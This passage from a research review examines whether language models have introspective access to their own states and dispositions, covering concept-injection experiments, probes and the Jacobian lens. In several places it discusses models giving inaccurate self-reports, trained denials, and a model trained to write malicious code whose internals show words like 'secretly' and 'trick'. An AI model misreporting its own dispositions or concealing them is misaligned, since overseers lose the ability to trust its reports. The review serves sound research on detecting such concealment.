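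These controls leave open the possibility, which Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that fine-tuning teaches a model two unconnected habits, choosing and describing its choices. The reports would then be accurate because both habits came from the same training, and changing the preference later would not change the report. The shared components that Atkinson and colleagues found are evidence against this for the faithful adapters as a group. But some of those adapters had low attribution similarity, and the researchers allow that these might be "correct confabulators", accurate for the wrong reason.

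Similar caution applies to training that improves self-predictions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one case, a model had misread a short piece of code because of its parameter names, and the question was whether renaming the parameters would change its answer. The skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it relies on privileged access, since a model could learn general facts about which edits matter.

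Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason why models differ so much in how well they report implanted preferences and ordinary dispositions. The computation that produces an answer determines whether it begins with a vowel, so training can connect a report to that fact, but no single computation represents how often a model gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations. An implanted preference may be more like the vowel case, because the same five weights apply every time Macbeth looks at a condo, and the model can store them in one place. If so, a model's access to a disposition would depend on how compactly it stores the disposition as well as how early, and the gambler, whose whole preference fits in a single vector, would be an unusually easy case.

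## Access that changes with the question and the setting

If Premise 2 is right and a model's access is the same in every context, rewording the question may change how readily the gambler says yes (the criterion c) but not how well its answers track whether it has the preference (the sensitivity d′). Researchers can test this by giving a model something definite to detect and changing only the text around the question.

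### One injection, 24 ways of asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Latent Introspection*. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. Their version of concept injection was stricter than Lindsey's because they switched the vector off before questioning the model, so it could not directly affect the answer.

This works because a language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads (the key-value cache) and uses them when it processes later tokens. The researchers added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a prewritten reply. Then they removed the vector and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. The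 transcript was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only through the stored results.

They did this for nine concepts, from cats and bread to truth and death, under four framings:

- accurate: the researchers told the model that they inject concepts into its activations
- false: they claimed to have fine-tuned its weights towards a concept
- vague: they said only that they could make a concept more salient, and asked whether any concept seemed salient
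- poetic: they asked whether anything was "echoing" and gave no mechanism

They paired each framing with either no background text or one of five texts of similar length. One text explained how a transformer could gain access to its own earlier states, then gave the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The others were Latin filler, a poetic passage about attention, a cheerful piece on gardening and a short history of introspection in human psychology.

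With the accurate framing and no background text, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. The model denied the injection even though the prompt stated, somewhat confusingly, that a concept had been injected. With the explanation of introspection added, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. Putting these probabilities into the signal detection formulas gives

$$d'_{\text{default}} = z(0.003) - z(0.002) = -2.75 + 2.88 = 0.13,$$

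$$d'_{\text{explanation}} = z(0.399) - z(0.008) = -0.26 + 2.41 = 2.15.$$

The criterion also fell, from 2.81 to 1.33. These figures are rough because they treat average probabilities as rates. Rounding means the default d′ could be anything from 0 to about 0.27, but the increase in d′ is far too large for rounding to explain. The 39.9% average might also combine near-certainty about some concepts with failure to detect others, in which case a d′ of 2.15 would not describe any particular concept.

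The researchers scored each combination of framing and background text by balanced accuracy, which averages the rate of correct yeses with an injection and the rate of correct noes without one, so chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy was 50.1% for the accurate framing without a background text and 84.0% for the vague framing with Latin filler. One combination, the accurate framing followed by the poetic passage, scored below chance. In that case, the model said yes 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one.

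The prompts that worked best were surprising. With the explanation of introspection, the model did better under the false framing (84%) than under the accurate one (70%). The Latin filler made little difference under either of these framings, but it helped more than any other text under the vague framing.

Larger models responded differently. Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 55% under the accurate framing alone and 79–94% with any background text, even one about gardening. Llama-3.3-70B reached 75.2% without a text but only 37.9% with the explanation of introspection, largely because it then said yes in 97% of trials without an injection. The 37.9% and 97% figures imply that it said yes in about 73% of trials with an injection.

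| Model (accurate framing) | Yes with injection | Yes without | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, no text | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Qwen 32B, explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Llama 70B, explanation | about 73% | 97% | −1.27 | −1.25 |

The explanation seems to have led Llama to answer yes to nearly everything. That explains the low criterion but not the negative sensitivity, which means that Llama was less likely to answer yes when there was an injection. Such strong dependence on the prompt may be limited to certain models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection worked across diverse prompts in the models they tested.

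### What the prompt changes

The explanation may have changed Qwen's access to the injection, its willingness to report it, or its understanding of the question. We would expect different results in each case.

If the explanation had only made Qwen more willing, it would have lowered the criterion and left d′ at 0.13. With a false alarm rate of 0.8%, the hit rate would then be

$$\Phi\big(z(0.008) + 0.13\big) = \Phi(-2.28) \approx 1.1\%,$$

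and the actual figure was 39.9%. Reluctance could work in another way, though. It could flatten the difference between the two cases just before the model answers, which would lower d′ at the output and leave an earlier signal intact.

The layer-by-layer results give this idea some support. Using the logit lens, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found no sign of the injection in the model's yes-or-no answer until about layer 48, well after the layers where they added the vector. The signal peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% with an injection, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across prompts. The model may always have had access, with the last layers suppressing it to varying degrees. This leaves open whether a signal that never affects the answer should count as access.

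But the prompt also affected what could be read from the model before the last layers. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read its choice at layer 62 and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $X$ and the chosen one $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}.$$

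The information that the model's choice gives about the injected concept ranges from 0 bits, if the choice reveals nothing, to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, if it always reveals the concept. Under the accurate framing, adding the explanation raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The highest value was 1.66 bits, for the poetic framing with the history of psychology. With that prompt, the model picked "death" in 89% of the trials where death was the injected concept, compared with 6% for the accurate framing with the explanation. Suppression in the final layers can't account for a difference that is already present at layer 62.

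It is less clear that naming the concept and noticing the injection are one ability. Across Qwen 32B's 24 prompts, mutual information correlated with what the researchers call detection sensitivity (r = 0.68), but this appears to be the hit rate, which also rises when a model says yes to everything. The researchers acknowledge that mutual information was highest where detection was at chance. Neither larger model showed a significant correlation.

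A true description of the procedure helped no more than a false one, which suggests that the prompt did not work mainly by improving the model's grasp of the question. The vague framing, however, changes what the model is asked. The model could register that a concept is prominent without registering any tampering, just as a person can notice a tune running through their head without any idea that someone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest something similar, since pretraining data would include few examples of a language model detecting changes to its activations. They also suggest that talk of a model's internals triggers trained denials, which the vague and poetic framings avoid. They cannot tell which explanation is right, and neither accounts for why Latin filler should help.

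Premise 2 could still hold if prompts changed only the model's willingness to report. For Qwen 32B, that explanation doesn't fit the rise in d′ or the changes at layer 62.

### Whether, where and what

The form of the question matters too. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama 3.1 8B had to answer "YES" or "NO" when asked whether it detected an injected thought at a given sentence. Without an injection, its score for "NO" exceeded its score for "YES" by 3.96. A strong injection at the first layer moved the difference 3.19 towards "YES", so the average answer was still "NO". Subtracting the model's initial preference for "NO" gives an accuracy of 97.3%. But the same injection moved the answers to factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" by 3.22. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the apparent detection could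 be fully explained without introspection.

The researchers then showed the same model ten sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A general push towards "yes" would not help it pick the right sentence, and a preference for certain positions cannot explain the result either, because the researchers injected each sentence in turn. For the same reason, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measures introspection with this task and the comparison of injection strengths. The yes-or-no question alone would have suggested that the model had no access.

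Access also depends on the layer where the disturbance arises. The model could locate injections in the first few layers but was at or below chance for injections from layer 11 onwards. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier tokens) in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the affected sentence. The model then took until about layer 20 to turn this into an answer, while the disturbance faded. An injection in a late layer leaves too few layers to produce the answer.

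This explanation makes the achievement look modest, because the model may only be copying the number of an unusual sentence that attracts its attention. The injection still causes the report, so the model has access in the causal sense. But Lindsey also requires the model to represent that something has happened to it, and it could copy the number without doing so. The researchers had also written the beginning of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model had no opportunity to deny detecting one.

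A model can also detect that a concept has been injected without correctly identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers but identified the concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

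Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. These mistakes look more like the words a model produces when it has to name something than like the result of partial access to the content. With partial access, we would expect mistakes related to the injected concept, such as "mountains" for "volcanoes".

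Further experiments suggest that detection and naming depend on different processes. When the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the concept, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often for injections in later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is, with the continuing injection sometimes steering it towards the right word. They compare this to a 1977 account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people can notice something about their own processing and then invent an explanation for it.

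They don't accept that the list experiment with Qwen 32B shows the model recognising content. An injection's effects can persist in the stored results and sway the choice of a number without the model recognising them as what it detected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues grant this. The two groups therefore agree that information about the concept persists and disagree mainly over whether to call its influence introspection.

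If the injected concept was volcanoes, the answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought about apples" is a false report. The model wasn't concealing the volcanoes, and it wasn't unable to report on its state either, since it correctly reported that a thought had been injected. A defender of Premise 2 could fairly reply in this case that the presence of a concept and its identity are two facts, and that access to each may be constant. But that doesn't explain the results from the 24 prompts, where the fact mostly stayed the same and the wording changed.

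### Self-ratings over the course of a conversation

An injection is artificial, and access might be steadier for states that arise by themselves. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied "emotive states" in Llama-3.2-3B. These are directions in the model's activations, such as the one that separates happy from sad responses, and the term does not imply that the model feels anything. Another model simulated the user in 40 conversations of ten turns on everyday topics. After each turn, the researchers asked Llama to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9, without showing it its earlier ratings. They compared each rating with a probe's reading of Llama's previous reply, taken before they asked for the rating.

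The ratings the model actually gave were nearly useless. At a typical turn, it used between 1.1 and 3.9 different numbers on average across all 40 conversations, depending on the concept, and from turn 4 onwards its rating for focus never varied. So the researchers calculated the average rating implied by the probabilities of all ten digits,

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i).$$

A model that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40% has an expected rating of 6.6. If the probabilities become 90% and 10%, the expected rating rises to 6.9, although 7 is still the most probable answer. The expected ratings followed the probe readings, with rank correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlations were between −0.11 and 0.17. Whether this model has access to its state therefore depends on whether one reads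 the digit it gives or the probabilities of the possible ratings.

The match between ratings and probe readings also changed as the conversations went on. Martorell and Bianchi measured how much of the variation in ratings a steadily rising function of the probe reading can explain. Between the first turn and the tenth, this share rose by 0.31 for happiness, 0.27 for interest and 0.17 for focus, and fell by 0.28 for impulsivity. The slope relating ratings to probe readings also changed for all four concepts. Conversations that begin alike and then diverge would improve the match without any better access, because there would be more variation to detect, but that alone would not change the slope. Steering the model along one concept's direction also improved the match for a different concept, in some cases by 0.30.

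The ratings may not require introspection, however. The model can read the whole conversation, so it could judge how cheerful its last reply sounded, as any other reader could. The researchers showed that steering the model towards "happy" raises its happiness rating, so the state does affect the report. But a "happy" vector may just make the matching answer more likely, as a "risk" vector may for the gambler. The changes from turn to turn could then be in how clearly the text reveals the mood.

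### Fragile access or a habit of saying yes?

A sceptic can take this variation as a sign that the model never had any access. On the simplest version of the objection, an injection makes the model say yes more often, and the prompt affects only the size of that increase. *Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of Lindsey's experiment using open models, supports this objection by showing that injections raise the score for "YES" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" If the objection is right, the model has no access in any context, so Premise 2 still holds.

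The objection seems correct for yes-or-no answers from Llama 3.1 8B, because the shift on control questions matched the shift on the real question almost exactly. It fits the results for Qwen 32B much less well, because under the accurate framing an injection changed that model's probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers.

This control could miss a large general bias towards "yes". With the explanation of introspection, an injection multiplied the odds of a "yes" about 82 times, raising the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. If the model gives a "yes" to "Are you a human?" a probability of 0.001%, the same multiplication raises it to only 0.08%, which would go unnoticed. Questions on which the model is undecided, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test, because multiplying even odds by 82 would raise the probability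 of "yes" from 50% to almost 99%. On those questions, the probability changed by at most 8 percentage points on average. So a uniform push towards "yes" does not explain the increase, at least if the model was undecided on each of them.

An injection does change some answers unrelated to introspection. On questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts it shifted more than it did on the question about the injection. Bias probably explains part of the effect for those prompts.

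Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same size. Across 16 of the prompts, these raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The model is therefore not reacting to just any disturbance. However, it might have only a generic anomaly signal that responds to any meaningful concept that is out of place, and random vectors would not trigger it. Lederman and Mahowald hold a view close to this.

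The researchers' own controls gave mixed results. Injections hardly affected Qwen3-235B's answers to most plain factual questions, though it claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. But when the control questions copied the experiment's format, including its mention of interventions on half the trials, Qwen became much more suggestible. With the strongest injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It claimed to detect real injections more often than it made either of these claims. For injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, though it had no evidence about that model, so its claims about itself at those layers are weak evidence of introspection.

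Lederman and Mahowald first treated the gap between questions about Qwen itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer. With an equally long prompt about Qwen, detection of early-layer injections fell to a similar level. A short prompt about another model restored some of the gap, but it used an unfamiliar conversation format, so they remain cautious. Their change of view is a good reason to distrust any conclusion about access that rests on one pair of prompts.

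As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that models that seem to detect injections cannot reliably tell them from matched changes to the input text. They reply that changing the input also changes the model's internal states, so a model could have access to the change but be confused about where it came from. They did not test whether Qwen 32B can tell the two apart.

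Bias cannot explain how Llama 8B picks the right sentence out of ten, and an anomaly signal still counts as access to something. A result that changes with the wording can come from either a weak signal or a bias, and only d′ separates the two.

Much less is known about dispositions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran one exploratory test, using a version of Qwen 32B that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. They injected the difference between its activations and the original model's as a vector. On average, the probability of "yes" rose by 2.0 points on the question about the injection and by 16.6 points on undecided questions like the one about pineapple, so they do not count this as detection. With the poetic framing and no background text, however, it rose by 32.9 points on the injection question and barely changed on control questions. One success among 24 prompts could easily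 be luck. It could also be the only wording that lets the model detect the injection, and finding out would require repeating that prompt with new vectors.

To test the gambler, researchers would likewise need to try many wordings, both on it and on unmodified copies of the model. Otherwise, a prompt that makes every model say yes, as the explanation did for Llama 70B, would look like one that gave the gambler access to its preference.

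## Information that is inside the model but does not reach the answer

According to Premise 3, a model has access to any information about its dispositions that is encoded inside it. Read broadly, this premise is too strong, because it gives a model access to every disposition it acts on. The gambler's weights make it take risks, for example, so its preference for risk must be encoded somewhere. On this reading, "cannot report" would never explain a false self-report.

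A defender of the premise probably means something narrower: the information is present in the activations while the model answers, and a simple probe can read it. But information can be "in the model" in several senses:

- Decodable: an outside classifier can recover the information from the activations.
- Used: the information affects what the model does, so altering it inside the model alters the behaviour.
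- Poised for report: the information is in a form that would shape the model's words if a question called for it.
- Reported: the model states it.

Each of these can hold without the next. Introspective access is a capacity to report, so it requires information that is available for report or becomes available when someone asks. A probe shows only that the information can be decoded.

### A probe that succeeds while the model guesses

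*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a model's own answers at different stages of training. It mainly uses the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, whose developers have published copies from throughout pretraining.

Their task resembles the one in which Llama 8B had to pick an altered sentence out of ten. In their version, the researchers listed nine short sentences in the prompt, such as "The dog barks loudly", and warned the model that one or more might be altered in its internal processing. They chose one sentence and added a vector to the activation at each of its tokens. In the main comparison, this vector was four times as long as a typical activation at that layer. The prompt stopped just before the number of the altered sentence, and the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest score counted as the model's answer.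 Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The probe was trained on 288 labelled examples and read the layer 24 activation at the prompt's final token.

| Training stage | Vector added at | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The early copy came from step 1,000 of a first training stage that ran to step 656,000. It had no post-training, so nobody had trained it to deny anything. Yet Premise 3 implies that it had access to the location, which would leave reluctance as the only explanation for its wrong answers. Between this copy and the released model, the probe's accuracy hardly changed, while the model's own accuracy rose by almost 80 points.

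A model so early in training may be unable to follow the question, in which case its failure would be little evidence about introspection. The layer 6 result avoids this problem because the released model can do the task, answering correctly 89.6% of the time when the vector enters at layer 0. When the vector enters at layer 6, the probe's accuracy falls by 16 points and the model's by 52. This fits the hypothesis that a model cannot report a preference it stores too late, although layer 6 is still early in a model with 64 layers.

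The researchers could even decode the location from an untrained network. At the same settings, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy on OLMo before its first training step, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The network's weights were still random, so the information could not have been guiding useful behaviour, and the network could not have been concealing it.

A further experiment used three other random networks, with no instructions and no question. With an even stronger vector, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% without an injection. When the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the trace disappeared from those tokens completely. Attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones in any transformer, trained or not, so a decodable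 trace can be a by-product of the architecture.

A probe that finds a disposition therefore does not show that the model is concealing it. If a probe can tell the gambler from a copy that was not fine-tuned, fine-tuning has changed the activations, but almost any fine-tuning would do that. The probe also learns from labelled examples which pattern goes with which answer. Without such training, the gambler can report its preference only if the pattern is already connected to a word like "risk-seeking".

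A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. Probes that had learned to find the altered sentence in random networks fell to chance accuracy when the researchers removed the numbers from the sentences. Rubin and colleagues point out that the networks may still have encoded the altered sentence's location in a form those probes could not detect.

### Reports at chance in eight models

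Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a gap similar to OLMo's in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Developers had already trained these models as assistants, so the gap is harder to attribute to base models being bad at answering questions. Ferrara gave the models ordinary benchmark questions, altered part of their internal computation, and asked them whether it had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run with the same questions and no alteration.

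To score the reports, Ferrara used a measure called AUROC,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{sham}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{sham}}),$$

where $g$ is how strongly the model indicates that something changed. A model that always says yes scores 0.5, the same as one that guesses, and a perfect detector scores 1. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about 0.5007. Since a failure to find an effect can just mean too little data, Ferrara also calculated how large an effect the data left room for, which was less than 0.15 percentage points. Linear probes on the same activations detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. They made no errors at all on new cases when they read the last layer before the answer.

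Ferrara also checked that the test could detect a successful report. After fine-tuning on 400 altered and 400 sham runs, Qwen2.5-7B classified all 200 new cases correctly. So a little training is enough to connect this information to the answer. The training may have created that connection, though, so the result doesn't show that the original model had access to the information.

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. That is reasonable for these models and this wording, but every model received the same system prompt, which told it to act as a careful introspection assistant. Qwen 32B's detection of injections depended heavily on its prompt, so a different prompt might have changed Ferrara's result too.

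One of the eight models also complicates the result. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.647) \approx 0.53,$$

which is low but clearly above zero. The model may have had weak evidence that never crossed its threshold for changing its answer. Or the alteration may have disturbed the confidence rating directly, as it could disturb any other output. Ferrara calls the second possibility first-order leakage and contrasts it with second-order access, in which one part of the computation reads the state of another. Either way, the information affected something the model produced without affecting its answer to the question.

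### Finding what a model is poised to say

To find out what a model is poised to report, researchers need a tool based on the model's own output. Gurnee and colleagues built one at Anthropic, called the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Imagine nudging the activation $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian matrix records how much each number in a final activation changes for a small change in each number of $h_\ell$. In a single prompt, these effects depend heavily on what the prompt is about, so the researchers averaged them over a thousand prompts and over token positions:

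$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t,$$

where $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where they measure its effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's vocabulary matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

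The norm step is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across contexts. The logit lens skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that a direction means the same thing at every layer. This works well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

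For example, when Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 70% of trials.

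Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. These components never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so we would expect those directions to affect what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues ran a better test using concept vectors made without the lens, by Lindsey's method. They split each vector into its J-space component, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, and scaled both parts to the same size. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and used one part or the other to swap the item for a different one. The new item was among Claude's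 top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space component, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented the remainder from recreating the concept in the J-space in later layers.

An outside classifier could presumably identify the concept from either part, since each comes from a vector specific to that concept, but only the small part had much effect on the report. The same was true of reasoning with unspoken steps. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, or 6% when the remainder could not act through the J-space.

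### Processing that bypasses the J-space

Information can guide Claude's behaviour without passing through the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when told to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were similar across eight passages. Claude seems to represent the language in more than one way, and its answers about the language depend on a representation that it doesn't need for continuing the text.

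Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal width. To continue it, Claude has to track the number of characters in a line so it can break the line in the right place. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and an intervention that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. Claude was using the count, but the count was not ready to be reported. When the researchers asked for the line width, numbers appeared in the J-space and Claude answered 46. The same intervention now changed its answer to 65.

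Asking a model about information inside it does not always produce an accurate report, though a defender of Premise 3 could say that Claude had access to the count because it only had to be asked. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, point to earlier research by the same group in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. The gambler's preference might be like the line width, which a question can bring into the J-space, or like the method of addition, which the model did not report accurately. Detecting the preference with a probe would not show which.

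Information can also be available to report and go unreported. The simplest reason is that nobody asks for it. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" ranked first in the lens readout. Qwen 32B's signal of an injection, which faded in the last layers, may be an example of such information going unreported even though someone asked. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens also showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

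A readout like that is better evidence of concealment than a successful probe, because it shows words that the model is inclined to say. It would still be hard to interpret in the gambler's case, because a question about risk activates the concept of risk in any model that understands the question. Finding "risk" in the J-space just before the gambler says no would mean little unless it was absent in untouched copies of the model. Even then, a single word is not a claim by the model about itself, and the lens covers only concepts with single-token names.

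A missing word is also ambiguous. Swaps worked poorly for small numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether Claude computes with them outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't correspond to number words.

### Access consciousness and blindsight

Research on human consciousness inspired these experiments. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, from access consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that a state is access conscious in Block's sense if it is available for free use in reasoning and for the direct control of action, including speech. This definition concerns how information flows, so a machine could meet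 it whether or not it has experiences. Information that is available for report but not for reasoning does not qualify.

Blindsight is the standard example of information that guides people's behaviour without introspective access. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When pressed to guess where a light is in that area, or which way something is moving, they do much better than chance. The information has clearly reached their brain and influences their guesses, but we don't accuse them of lying when they say they see nothing.

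The parallel with blindsight has limits. On the usual view, people with blindsight are telling the truth about their experience when they report seeing nothing, whereas the gambler's "no" is false. Some researchers suggest instead that these people have faint, degraded vision and are cautious about calling it seeing, which would make blindsight partly a matter of a high criterion. People with blindsight can also do better than chance when they have to choose from a fixed set of answers, but the early copy of OLMo could not. And a person can show what they have registered by pointing or reaching, while a language model's behaviour and its reports usually both consist of text, which makes them harder to separate.

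Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing Claude with a task also used to study blindsight, in which people have to avoid the response that the information favours. This seems to require deliberate control. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name the country, but when asked for a different one, Claude failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Even within the J-space, information can therefore be available for one purpose but not for another.

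### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space has several features of such a workspace. The model can report the J-space's contents, which are a small selection of what the model represents, and many different computations can use them.

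Dehaene and Naccache are less sure that information enters the J-space as it enters the human workspace. They argue that a stimulus in the brain either sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity, called ignition, or quickly fades. The J-space also seemed too large to them, with about 25 active concepts compared with three or four items in human working memory. Partly in response, Gurnee and colleagues ran further analyses. They found that the later layers quickly settled on one interpretation when the input was ambiguous, and that the 25 concepts came down to around six distinct ideas. Dehaene and Naccache still see important differences, including that a transformer lacks self-sustaining activity and has no body or lasting personal memories that could support a sense of self.

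If concepts enter the J-space by ignition, all at once or not at all, a model's access to a concept at a given moment could be all-or-nothing. Partial access would then mean that the concept gets in only some of the time. This would partly support Premise 1 for current states, but it would not help much with lasting dispositions. A gambler whose preference enters the J-space in seven conversations out of ten still doesn't simply have or lack access to it.

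Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about the workspace. They find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are privileged, in that the model can report and reason with them, but think these may not form a unified system. The weaker claim is enough to distinguish between information that researchers can decode and information that is available for the model to report. Anthropic studied its own models and invited both commentaries, so independent work is especially valuable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

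### Is it introspection if everything runs on hidden states?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise a more basic objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. When a model classifies a review as positive, it computes the answer from its hidden states (its activations), as it does for every task, and nobody calls that introspection. If researchers define a label by the model's hidden states and the model gets the label right, the task looks introspective only because outsiders can't see those states. The model may just be doing another classification task.

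They make the argument precise with mutual information. Let $t$ be the text, $h(t)$ the hidden states it produces, and $y$ the correct label. A task tests privileged access if

$$I(t; y) \text{ is low and } I(h(t); y) \text{ is high},$$

so that the label is hard to predict from the text alone but easy to predict from the hidden states. The hidden states can't contain anything about the text that the text itself lacks. What they add is how this particular model processes it. Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary for introspection but not sufficient. In the strong sense, introspection also needs a second-order process, a computation that takes a representation of another computation in the same system as its input. They argue that behaviour alone can't establish this.

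Experiments by Singh and colleagues show how a task can appear to involve introspection without requiring it. In one, they compared injections with matched changes to the input. When they told Llama 3.1 70B in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, the model often reported an injected thought, although they had not altered its activations. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that some prompts probably produce hidden states much like those after an injection.

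In another experiment, Singh and colleagues re-examined a finding that models can learn to label sentences according to their own activations. The sentences described everyday actions, and the labels depended on a direction in the activations that tracked whether the action was wrong. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the actions. The researchers removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before fitting the direction, and accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

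This result also counts against Premise 3. The new labels still came directly from the models' activations, so the information was decodable by construction. Like probes, the models had labelled examples to learn from, up to several hundred in the prompt, but they still barely learned to report the information.

The objection is strongest against the claim that models have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves. Singh and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out introspection, and they accept that models could more easily meet a weaker definition of it. Introspective access in the causal sense does not require a dedicated ability, because ordinary computation can connect a preference to a report. We still need to ask whether the gambler's preference is poised for report, because the answer affects how we should explain the gambler's "no".

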